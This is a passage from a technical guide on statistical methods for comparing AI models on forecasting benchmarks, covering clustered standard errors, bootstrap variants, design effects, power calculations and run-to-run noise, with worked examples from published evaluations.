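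Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks that contain groups of related questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered divided by ordinary standard error | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages of text) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
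| RACE-H (questions about passages of text) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

MGSM is close to the running example, with clusters of ten and an implied ρ of about 0.28. But these ratios are for single models' scores. Pairing removes the difficulty that a passage poses for both models, so the design effect for a difference could be much smaller. It could also be larger if one model is consistently better at certain passages.

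The most extreme case comes from *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark that derives many questions from each rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90 and the design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample of roughly 130. For a model that answered 75% of questions correctly, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The benchmark could not separate the three leading models, which were within one point of each other.

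### Choosing the clusters

As a practical rule, two questions belong in the same cluster if a single surprise could change both answers. This usually means grouping market questions by event, and grouping dataset questions at least by series, across all horizons and any later rounds that reuse it. Questions about share prices or the weather may need grouping by resolution date instead, because values measured on the same day tend to move together. It is best to choose the grouping before looking at the results, since each grouping gives a different p-value.

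If clusters are too narrow, the standard error will be too small. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, with about eight forecast dates for each question. They treated each question as an independent unit, which accounts for the correlation between forecasts made on different dates for the same question. But 65 of the questions were about which side would control a particular place, and only three of those resolved yes. A sudden collapse of the front could have changed many of the 65 answers together, so the effective number of independent units may be far below 111.

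Sometimes no single grouping is enough, because a question about one share price is related both to questions about the same share on other dates and to questions about other shares on the same date. Two-way clustering handles both. The analyst calculates the variance of the mean difference three times, clustering by series, by date, and by each combination of series and date, then adds the first two variances and subtracts the third, which would otherwise be counted twice. If the three standard errors were 0.0033, 0.0028 and 0.0020, the combined standard error would be √(0.0033² + 0.0028² − 0.0020²), or 0.0038, and model A's lead would be only 1.3 standard errors. If every series appears on just one date, clustering by date is enough.

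An analyst can also mistake a benchmark's intended mixture of questions for clustering. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) divided the maths benchmark MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. When each simulated test took all its problems from 12 of the groups, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every test had the same mixture of groups, they contained it 99% of the time, and no correction was necessary. ForecastBench fixes the weights of market and dataset questions at half each, so an analyst should calculate a clustered standard error within each type and then combine the two. Otherwise, a steady gap between the types would look like correlation.

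### Too few clusters

The clustered formula can't reliably estimate how much cluster totals vary from only a handful of clusters. Qiu tested the problem on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants from each school maths template. About three quarters of the variance in the model's success was between templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates.

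Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using clustered standard errors, raised coverage with ten templates to 85%, which is still too low. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software repositories, intervals from the same method contained the true score 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that clustered standard errors perform poorly in small samples. Among the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model with explicit clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

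A partial remedy is to use the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The 95% interval then extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the estimate with ten clusters, and 2.04 with 33, the number of rounds ForecastBench had run by August 2026. With a single forecast date, as in FABench's first release, clustering by date is impossible.

Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from other data. Ten randomly chosen SWE-bench submissions were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much concentrating tasks in two or more repositories changed the spread of a typical other submission's score, provided the prediction accounted for how the tasks were drawn from a limited pool. Individual submissions varied much more, with ρ between 0.007 and 0.073 for nine in ten of them. A forecasting benchmark could estimate ρ from earlier rounds in the same way, but estimates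 from quiet rounds would be a poor guide to the correlation during a war or a financial crisis.

### Dependence over time

Clustering by round assumes that rounds are independent. Rounds two weeks apart are not, because a 30-day forecast made on 1 March covers much of the same period as one made on 15 March.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for this situation in 1995. Applied to a forecasting benchmark, it starts from the average score difference in each round and asks whether the mean of those averages is zero. Correlation within a round does not matter, because each round counts as one observation. To allow for correlation between rounds, the test uses

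Var(mean) = (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/T.

Here T is the number of rounds, γ₀ is the variance of the round averages, and γₖ is the covariance between averages k rounds apart. The sum stops at h − 1, where h is the number of rounds that a forecast spans. If rounds start every two weeks and forecasts run for 30 days, two more rounds begin before the first resolves, so h is 3.

Suppose the running example consists of 30 such rounds with 100 questions each, and the round averages have a standard deviation of 0.012. Treating the rounds as independent gives a standard error of 0.0022 and a z of −2.3. If averages one round apart have a correlation of 0.4 and those two rounds apart 0.1, the variance of the overall mean is multiplied by 1 + 2(0.4 + 0.1) = 2. The standard error becomes 0.0031 and z becomes −1.6. A widely used correction for short series, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, moves z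 slightly closer to zero, to −1.5.

The method works less well for long horizons. A 180-day forecast overlaps with the next 12 rounds, and 33 rounds are too few to estimate 12 covariances reliably. The sum can even be negative.

### Gambling on one scenario

Shared causes can also reward overconfidence. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a model that forecasts the events of 2025 from September 2024, before the US presidential election. An honest forecast averages over both possible winners. A model that assumes one winner will do very well on many questions if it is right and very badly if it is wrong, so it has a better chance of finishing first.

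The paper illustrates this with coins. A hidden fair toss decides whether the other coins each land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. A gambler forecasts 67% heads on every coin, while an honest forecaster says 50%. On the logarithmic score, the gambler averages 0.64 if the coins favour heads and 0.87 if they favour tails, while the honest forecaster averages 0.69 in both cases.

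The gambler's Brier score is 0.222 or 0.333, with an expected value of 0.278, and the honest forecaster's is 0.25. Yet in an ordinary paired test on 3,000 coins, the gambler would be about ten standard errors ahead half the time. The correlation ρ between score differences is only one ninth, but because all the coins belong to a single cluster, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is nine, however many coins there are. A clustered standard error would not help, because there is only one cluster.

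With many models on a leaderboard, some will have favoured whichever scenario came true, even if they weren't deliberately gambling on it. The paper says it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, and notes that their forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. It recommends testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates. Using later resolution dates alone is not enough, because every forecast made in September 2024 depends on the same unknown winner.

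### What forecasting benchmarks do

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume independent questions and may therefore overstate the evidence for differences between models. They are "somewhat reassured" by the variety of their topics and sources. That variety limits the effect of any one war or market crash, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between versions of a question with different horizons, or between combinations built from the same questions.

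Their published intervals suggest that they counted forecasts as independent. The full set had five times as many questions as the human subset, which would normally make an interval about 2.2 times narrower, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval, as seen earlier, was four times narrower. The different mix of questions could explain part of this discrepancy. A p-value of 0.01 rises above 0.05 once the design effect passes 1.7. With an average of 6.4 forecasts per question, a ρ of about 0.14 within questions would produce a design effect that large. The significant gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in that round is therefore less secure than its p-value implies.

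Other benchmarks change how they weight or select questions. In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus weighted some questions to counteract possible correlation between their outcomes. Without the weights, the top ten bots would have been the same, but eighth and tenth place would have been swapped. Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), gives each event the same total weight, however many questions it has. FABench allows one main question per family of events and at most two per theatre of conflict.

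Giving each event equal weight is the most precise choice if the score differences on all questions about an event are perfectly correlated. If ρ is lower, equal weighting discards information, and the ideal weight for each question in a cluster of m is proportional to 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In a cluster of ten with a ρ of one third, each question would get a quarter of the weight of a stand-alone question. Weighting also changes what the average measures, from accuracy per question to something closer to accuracy per event. A clustered standard error is still needed, because questions about the same event remain correlated after weighting.

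Some recent work still treats questions as independent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares models on 3,000 Polymarket questions by resampling individual questions. On about 1,500 later questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a significant difference by the paper's test. Sampling 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 reduces the problem, because the sample is unlikely to include many questions about one event. However, shared price movements could still make many of the 178 cryptocurrency questions in the later group correlated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also assume independent markets in their formulas, but recommend cluster-robust standard errors for rounds with several markets on the same election.

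A search found no published design effect for Brier score differences between models on forecasting questions. The closest figures are from Khandoga and colleagues, who report correlations of 0.008 to 0.141 across forecast dates within the same market question. With about eight dates per question, these imply design effects of 1.1 to 2.0. But the researchers measured forecasts mainly against later market prices, and their figures exclude any correlation between different questions about the war.

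Without a measured value, an analyst can report how large the design effect would have to be to change the conclusion. For models A and B, the difference stops being significant at a design effect of 2.4, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.16 in clusters of ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) similarly recalculates the calibration scores of 453 human experts, which work like p-values, under assumed design effects. If the questions are treated as independent, 75% of the experts score below 0.05, compared with 61% at a design effect of 1.5 and 53% at 2.

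## Bootstrap intervals and p-values

The standard errors so far came from formulas. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates chance error by computation instead. The analyst treats the benchmark's questions as a stand-in for all the questions it could have included, draws many new sets from the benchmark's questions, and measures how much the result varies from set to set.

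### The paired bootstrap step by step

1. For each of the 3,000 questions, keep the scores of models A and B together, or just keep the score difference.
2. Draw 3,000 questions at random with replacement. Some questions will appear two or more times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Calculate the mean score difference in the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 means.

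To get a 95% percentile interval, the analyst sorts the 10,000 means and takes the 250th and the 9,750th. In the running example these are about −0.0082 and −0.0018, the same limits the formula gave.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally accurate, so the redrawn means should centre on zero. Here they centre on −0.005. The analyst therefore first recentres the score differences by subtracting the observed mean, which adds 0.005 to each. The p-value is then the share of redrawn means at least 0.005 from zero in either direction. About 23 in 10,000 are that far away, so p is 0.002.

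Karger and colleagues introduced this kind of test to ForecastBench, and *AIA Forecaster* follows them with 10,000 redraws of recentred differences. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) recentre the redrawn means instead of the individual differences, which makes no practical difference for an average. They trained a small language model to reconcile contradictory forecasts by GPT-5.1. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the small model reduced the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0012.

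If every question gets its own fresh run, the bootstrap includes run-to-run noise, because random variation between runs widens the spread of the score differences being resampled. *AIA Forecaster* cautions that the bootstrap leaves this noise out, which is too pessimistic in that case. However, the bootstrap can't separate how much of the spread comes from the runs and how much from the questions.

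### Redrawing whole clusters

Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, just as the ordinary formula does. If 40 questions concern one war, a redrawn set might contain 35 or 45 of them, but the war ends the same way in every set. In the version of the running example with 300 clusters of ten questions, this bootstrap would still give a standard error of 0.0016, about half the correct figure of 0.0033.

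The remedy is to draw clusters instead of questions:

1. Draw 300 clusters at random with replacement from the 300.
2. Include every question in each drawn cluster, with both models' scores, as many times as the cluster comes up.
3. Divide the total score difference by the total number of questions.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

The interval and the recentred p-value, 0.13, then match those from the clustered standard error. The same rules apply to choosing the clusters.

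Published analyses often resample individual questions. Dominus does so 2,000 times for each ForecastBench entry. The description in *AIA Forecaster* also mentions only question-level differences, although its MarketLiquid test set consists of 322 markets with five forecast dates each. The published p-value suggests that the actual calculation may have been different. On this set, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, with a p-value of 0.057. If the 1,610 questions were resampled individually, the score differences would need a standard deviation above 0.3 to produce this p-value, which would be surprising even for two unrelated forecasters. Resampling the 322 markets would imply a more believable standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.17.

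In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues chose their units more explicitly. They asked language models to forecast AI training runs from the first 20% of each run. There were 682 runs with eight forecast targets each, or 5,456 targets in total. Eight points on one curve are hardly independent, so the researchers always drew each run's targets together. For pretraining and fine-tuning, they drew whole lineages, meaning groups of runs that continued or branched off from one another. For reinforcement learning, they drew runs, and for 232 runs shared by the public, they drew from the 184 owners.

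On reinforcement-learning runs, Claude Opus 5 beat a curve-fitting program by 0.29 on the study's skill score, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.41. On pretraining runs its lead was 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11. The first interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the 150 reinforcement-learning runs came from only twenty-odd repositories, and runs from one repository probably resemble each other.

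### The wild cluster bootstrap

Redrawing clusters works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, described earlier, it produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Economists developed the wild cluster bootstrap for this situation. It keeps every cluster and randomises signs instead:

1. Divide the mean score difference by its clustered standard error.
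2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, reverse the sign of every score difference in that cluster.
3. Recalculate the ratio from step 1.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of ratios at least as far from zero as the original.

For a simple mean difference, this amounts to the sign-flip test applied to clusters instead of questions. It assumes that, if the models are equally accurate, a cluster's total is as likely to favour A by a given amount as to favour B by the same amount.

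Suppose the 3,000 questions came from eight forecasting rounds of 375 each. The average score differences in these rounds, in thousandths, were −11, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −2 and +3, so the overall mean is still −0.005. If a coin flip decided the sign of each round's difference, there would be 256 possible outcomes, and in six of them the mean would be at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

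| Method | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired test on 3,000 questions, treated as independent | 0.002 |
| Recentred bootstrap that redraws whole rounds | 0.0005 |
| t-test on the eight round averages | 0.012 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.023 |

Resampling the rounds gives the smallest p-value, so it is the least cautious of these methods. Eight rounds give only a rough estimate of how much rounds vary, and unlike the t-test and the wild bootstrap, this method doesn't account for that uncertainty.

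With five or fewer clusters, the wild bootstrap cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Five clusters allow 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six clusters it is 2/64, or 0.031. Zhao and colleagues report this value for a side experiment in which two language models predicted which of two training runs would end with the lower loss. In all six random seeds, both models did better than a rule that picked whichever run was currently ahead. The experiment had dozens of pairs of runs, but the clusters were the six seeds, so the p-value could not have been lower.

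### Averages of two question types

The equal weighting of market and dataset questions affects the precision of ForecastBench's overall score. If the score differences have variances σ²(M) and σ²(D), and there are n(M) market forecasts and n(D) dataset forecasts, the variance of the overall difference is

¼ × [σ²(M)/n(M) + σ²(D)/n(D)].

When the two variances are equal, the overall score is as precise as a plain average of

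4 × n(M) × n(D) / [n(M) + n(D)]

forecasts. This equals the total only if the two types are equally numerous.

| Question set | Market forecasts | Dataset forecasts | Total | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, first round | 897 | 5,492 | 6,389 | about 3,080 |
| The part that humans also answered | 76 | 422 | 498 | about 260 |
| Test set of Yuan and colleagues | 243 | 1,344 | 1,587 | about 820 |

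The equivalent number cannot exceed four times the size of the smaller group. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions by Dominus's count, so, assuming equal variance, their overall score is no more precise than an average of 228 forecasts, however many dataset questions they answered. The loss of precision is smaller if score differences vary less on market questions, as they may when both models stay close to the market price.

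Correlation among the market questions, the scarcer type, would increase the chance error more than correlation among the dataset questions. In the first round, the market half supplied about 86% of the variance of the overall difference, again assuming equal variances. A design effect of 4 among the dataset forecasts alone would therefore raise the total variance by only about 42%. Yuan and colleagues kept several resolution dates for the same dataset question and resampled them separately, which understates the chance error. But the design effect among their dataset questions would have to exceed about 12 to raise the p-value of 0.0012 above 0.05.

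A bootstrap for a score that gives market and dataset questions equal weight should be stratified, meaning that it draws each type separately. Yuan and colleagues draw 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions each time, average each group, and then average the two results. Pooling all the forecasts and taking a plain average would test a different score. In ForecastBench's first round, pooling would reduce the weight of market forecasts from 50% to 14% and increase Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o from about 0.004 to 0.013.

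Drawing from one pool but still averaging the types separately is a less serious mistake. The number of market forecasts would then vary by about 28 either way, which hardly matters when there are 897. Such variation matters more when there are 57, and there is no reason to add it if the comparison treats the number of each type as fixed.

A cluster can contain both question types, such as a market question about a ceasefire and a dataset question about violence in the same country. Resampling the two types separately would treat these questions as independent, so it is better to resample whole clusters and recalculate the average for each type in every resample.

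### When the bootstrap is worth the trouble

For a plain average over thousands of independent questions, the bootstrap and the formula give nearly identical results because both depend on the same differences. The formula takes a second to compute. The two-type average also has a simple formula. The bootstrap is more useful for scores that are not averages, because the analyst only has to recalculate the score for each redrawn set.

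The bootstrap is useful for measures that have no simple formula for an interval, such as the Brier Index, which involves a square root. Model A leads model B by 0.64 points on the index, and redrawing the questions would give an interval of about 0.2 to 1.1 points. The same applies to percentage improvements. A's Brier score is 3.2% lower than B's, with an interval of about 1.2% to 5.3%. This interval has to be computed from the ratio of the two scores in each redrawn set, because B's score varies too. Calibration measures that sort forecasts into bins also lack a simple formula.

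To compute the skill score in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao and colleagues divide the model's error on each training run by the error from simply repeating the last observed value. They take the geometric mean of these ratios within each group of runs, and then across groups. They repeat the whole calculation for each of their 2,000 redraws. They had to leave out 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs because repeating the last value was exactly right, which made the denominator zero.

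The bootstrap redraws only from the existing data, so if neither model has yet made a confident miss, no redrawn set will contain one, and an interval for the logarithmic score will be too narrow. If the data contain a single confident miss, about 37% of the redrawn sets will not include it.

### How many questions are enough?

Normal-theory intervals, such as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, rely on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent numbers approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested how many questions the approximation needs when each answer is either right or wrong. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy.

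In simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% normal-theory intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, even with 10,000 redraws. The same happened when the simulations compared two models on the same questions. The reason is easiest to see when a model answers all 20 questions correctly. Every redrawn set is then also perfect, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval for a single model's accuracy, neither of which collapses this way.

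Bowyer and colleagues consider normal-theory intervals appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but in their paper's title they advise against using them with "fewer than a few hundred". They give no exact threshold because it depends on the data. For forecasts, it depends especially on how skewed the score differences are.

Suppose A forecasts 1% and B forecasts 5% on each of 100 unrelated events, all with a true probability of 3%. The models are equally accurate, since 3% is halfway between their forecasts. A scores better than B by 0.0024 on each event that does not happen and worse by 0.0776 on each that does. If none of the events happens, which has a 5% chance, all the differences are identical, and both the formula and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width that puts A ahead. If exactly one happens, which has a 15% chance, the paired t-test gives a t of −2.0 and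 a p-value just below 0.05. So the t-test wrongly finds A better about a fifth of the time. With 3,000 such questions, about 90 events would happen and the problem would largely disappear.

Three thousand varied questions are plenty for a normal-theory interval if they are independent. But a leaderboard with thousands of forecasts can have a small-sample problem if its results depend on eight rounds or 57 market questions.

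### Common mistakes

The number of redraws limits how small a p-value can be. The usual p-value counts the observed result as one of the redraws, so 2,000 redraws cannot give a value below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. If none of the redrawn means is as extreme as the real one, the correct report is "p ≤ 0.0005", not "p = 0". The minimum doubles if the analyst counts one tail and multiplies by two. With 10,000 redraws it would then be about 0.0002, which would explain why that is the smallest p-value in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which used that many.

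P-values also vary with the random draws. Where the exact bootstrap p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 2,000 redraws is typically off by 0.005, and one from 10,000 by 0.002. A result of 0.047 from 2,000 redraws could easily exceed 0.05 with a different random seed. Intervals need fewer redraws. With 2,000, each end of a 95% interval is typically off by about 6% of a standard error. Corrections for many tests require much smaller p-values, which take more redraws to estimate. Extra redraws reduce the random error in the computation but add no information about the models.

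**Redrawing the two models separately.** If the analyst draws one set of questions for A and another for B, the luck they share no longer cancels. This amounts to the unpaired test, which found no significant difference in the running example.

Forgetting to recentre the redrawn means gives a "p-value" near 0.5 however large the real difference is, because about half of them lie at or beyond −0.005. A valid shortcut is to find the share of uncentred means on the other side of zero and double it. In the example, about 12 in 10,000 are on that side, which gives the two-sided p-value of 0.002. The shortcut works well when the redrawn means are spread symmetrically.

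For a roughly symmetric distribution, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value in the direction of the observed gap. The one-sided values of 0.14 to 0.41 in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on parity with superforecasters therefore correspond to two-sided values of about 0.28 to 0.82. Only the two-sided values are comparable with Wilson's two-sided 0.935 for professional forecasters and bots.

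*AIA Forecaster* does not state whether its p-values are one-sided or two-sided. On 76 market questions, the system scored 0.0753 and the superforecasters 0.0740, with a p-value of 0.43. If that value is two-sided, the per-question score differences had a standard deviation of only 0.015, far below the 0.10 or more that the same table implies for the market price against the superforecasters. If it is one-sided, the standard deviation was about 0.07, which is more plausible, and the two-sided p-value would be about 0.87. If the MarketLiquid p-value of 0.057 is also one-sided, its two-sided equivalent is about 0.11, which is weaker evidence that the market price beat the system.

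## How small a difference a few thousand questions can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when two models truly differ by a given amount. The smallest detectable difference is the true difference at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. In the running example, it is about 0.0046 Brier points if the 3,000 questions are independent and 0.0092 if the design effect is 4. A true difference as large as Model A's lead of 0.005 would therefore be detectable in the first case but not in the second.

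### From the variance to a sample size

The standard deviation of the per-question score differences, σ, is 0.09 in the example. The standard error of the mean difference is σ × √(design effect/n). The observed gap is statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls short of the threshold half the time, so the power is only 50%. An average lands more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

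smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(design effect/n).

Solving for n gives

number of questions = design effect × (2.8 × σ/difference)².

| Questions | Paired, independent | Paired, design effect of 4 | Unpaired, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0113 | 0.0225 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | 0.025 |
| 3,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0092 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.008 |

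Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many questions. Detecting a gap of 0.001, the smallest that a leaderboard with three decimals can show, would take about 64,000 independent questions. ForecastBench releases 250 market questions every two weeks, so collecting that many would take almost ten years even if every question resolved.

The column for a design effect of 4 applies when extra questions come in new clusters of ten. If they are about the same 300 events instead, the clusters get larger and the design effect grows. With a ρ of one third, the effective sample size then cannot exceed 300 divided by ρ, which is 900, so the smallest detectable difference cannot fall below 0.0084.

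An analyst can estimate σ before any question resolves. In the earlier variance formula, 4q(1 − q)(a − b)², the analyst already knows the forecasts a and b and only has to estimate the probability q, for example by using the market price. Forecasts from two versions of one model usually differ less than forecasts from two unrelated models, so their σ is usually smaller. If σ were 0.03, 3,000 independent questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.0015.

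The true difference in the formula should come from outside the data, for example from the smallest gap that would change someone's choice of model. Some analysts instead calculate power from the observed gap after the test, but this only restates the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of 50%.

### Detecting an edge over the market price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made the same calculation for Foresight Arena, where an agent's edge is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. They found that detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% power takes 348 resolved questions, while an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392 and an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567. At about seven questions per round, that is 50, 199 and 796 rounds.

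These figures use a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the critical value is 1.645 instead of 1.96. A two-sided test would need about 27% more questions: roughly 440, 1,770 and 7,060. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, that every event has even odds, and that the agent's forecast is typically 15 percentage points away from the price. Assuming even odds is cautious because it makes outcomes as variable as possible. But if the questions are correlated, the figures are too low, and a design effect of 2 would double them all.

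Of the paper's assumptions, the 15-point gap between forecast and price matters most. Suppose an agent's departures from the price are, on average, fully justified, so that when it forecasts 65% against a price of 50%, such events happen 65% of the time. Its expected edge is then the square of the gap, or 0.0225. With a typical gap of 5 points, the edge would be only 0.0025, while the standard deviation of the score difference would fall less sharply, from 0.15 to 0.05. Under the paper's other assumptions, detecting the edge therefore takes about 275 questions with a 15-point gap and about 2,500 with a 5-point gap.

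Nechepurenko and Shuvalov advise waiting for at least 20 rounds, or 140 questions, before drawing conclusions about rankings. By their formula, 140 questions would reliably detect only edges above 0.03. The paper's leaderboard names real models, but its scores are simulated and don't measure those models' performance. Three simulated agents that based their forecasts on the true probabilities led the simulated market by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 questions, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

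Dominus found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, so low statistical power is not the main explanation. The other 85 may have had no advantage over the price, or one too small to detect.

### Recent gaps between models

Some recent gaps are close to these limits, such as the 0.009 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.1 on about 1,500 Polymarket questions. With a σ of 0.09, the smallest detectable gap on that many questions would be 0.0065 if they were independent, but 0.013 with a design effect of 4.

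Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own in its spring 2026 tournament, all with the same prompt but most with different language models. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* ranks them by peer score, which measures accuracy relative to the other bots on the same questions, where higher is better.

| Rank | Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
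| 2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| 4 | o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| 12 | DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning version | 5.89 | 1.79 to 10.00 |

GPT-5.1 led Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 2.4 points on just under 300 questions. Peer scores already remove much of the luck that all bots share. If the remaining errors were independent, the standard error of that lead would be about 2.5 points, and detecting a true lead of this size would take roughly 2,500 questions. Even the twelfth model was only about 1.8 standard errors behind the first. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but they would be just as hard to separate in a 300-question season if the gaps and the spread were similar.

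Several similar comparisons together can give stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. A sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004, but Metaculus points out that this is too small because all eight comparisons used the same questions.

### Run-to-run noise

A language model can give 62% to an event in one run and 70% in the next. Wang splits the total variance of a score difference accordingly:

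total variance = question part + model part.

The question part is the variance across questions of the score difference between the two models, with each model's score averaged over infinitely many runs. The model part is the variance between runs on the same question, averaged over questions and summed over the two models. Averaging each model's scores over K runs per question divides the model part by K but doesn't change the question part, whose effect can be reduced only by adding questions.

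Wang found that the model part is usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, with about a thousand answers per problem from each model, the question part's standard error was typically less than half the model part's. On HumanEval, a plain paired test needed a gap of 8 percentage points for significance, and averaging reduced this to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs of a coding model on 500 programming tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints.

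Which part is larger depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On the programming test CRUXEval, the model part made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and the question part did at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for clusters.

Forecasting scores may well vary less from run to run than scores on mathematics problems. A model that answers a mathematics problem correctly 60% of the time scores either 0 or 1 on each run, which creates a lot of run-to-run noise. A forecaster that is equally unsure can give a probability of 60% every time. Its score still depends on whether the event happens, but every rerun is scored against the same outcome. The luck in that outcome therefore belongs to the question part, and rerunning the model can't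 remove it.

The size of the model part depends on how much the forecasts vary between runs. If a model's forecasts on one question have a standard deviation of s, its Brier score on that question has a variance of roughly 4s² times the squared error of its average forecast. The table applies this to models A and B, keeping the total σ at 0.09.

| Run-to-run standard deviation of each model's forecasts | Model part's share of the variance | Smallest detectable difference, one run | Average of five runs | Endless runs |
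|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 6% | 0.0046 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 5 percentage points | 37% | 0.0046 | 0.0039 | 0.0036 |
| 7 percentage points | 73% | 0.0046 | 0.0030 | 0.0024 |

When s is 2 points, running each question five times takes five times as many forecasts and adds almost no precision. When s is 7 points, it helps as much as increasing the number of questions from 3,000 to about 7,000. To find out which case applies, an analyst can ask each model every question twice and estimate s² as half the average squared difference between the two forecasts.

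Two mistakes are common when splitting the variance into a model part and a question part. Some benchmarks run the whole test several times and use the spread of the final scores as their error bar, which captures only the model part. The other mistake is to treat the variance of the averaged scores as the question part, although with five runs it still contains a fifth of the model part. On MATH-500, Wang found that not removing this fraction made the estimated question part wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

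### Averaging scores and averaging forecasts

Wang's method averages the scores of separate runs. This reduces the noise but leaves the expected score unchanged, so the average still measures the accuracy of a single forecast. A developer may instead average the forecasts and score the result, which also improves the expected score. The expected Brier score of a single forecast equals that of the model's long-run average forecast plus s², the variance of the forecasts between runs. Averaging K independent forecasts therefore lowers the expected score by s² × (1 − 1/K).

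With an s of 5 percentage points, averaging five forecasts improves the score by 0.002, or 40% of A's lead over B. If B's developer averages five forecasts and A's submits only one, part of the measured gap reflects the number of forecasts. Metaculus avoids this problem among its own bots by generally having each one forecast five times and submit an aggregate.

Averaging can change which model scores better. Suppose A scores 0.150 with an s of 2 points, and B scores 0.155 with an s of 8 points. Averaging enough forecasts from each would improve A's score to 0.1496 and B's to 0.1486. Wang gives a similar example from tests with fixed answers, where models that are right 60% and 90% of the time on every question would both score 100% if each took a majority vote over enough attempts. An analyst has to decide whether to compare single forecasts or averages, and then treat both models alike.

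### When no significant difference means equality

Each season Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots. The head-to-head score on a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. An average score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 82% of the professionals', as a geometric mean across questions.

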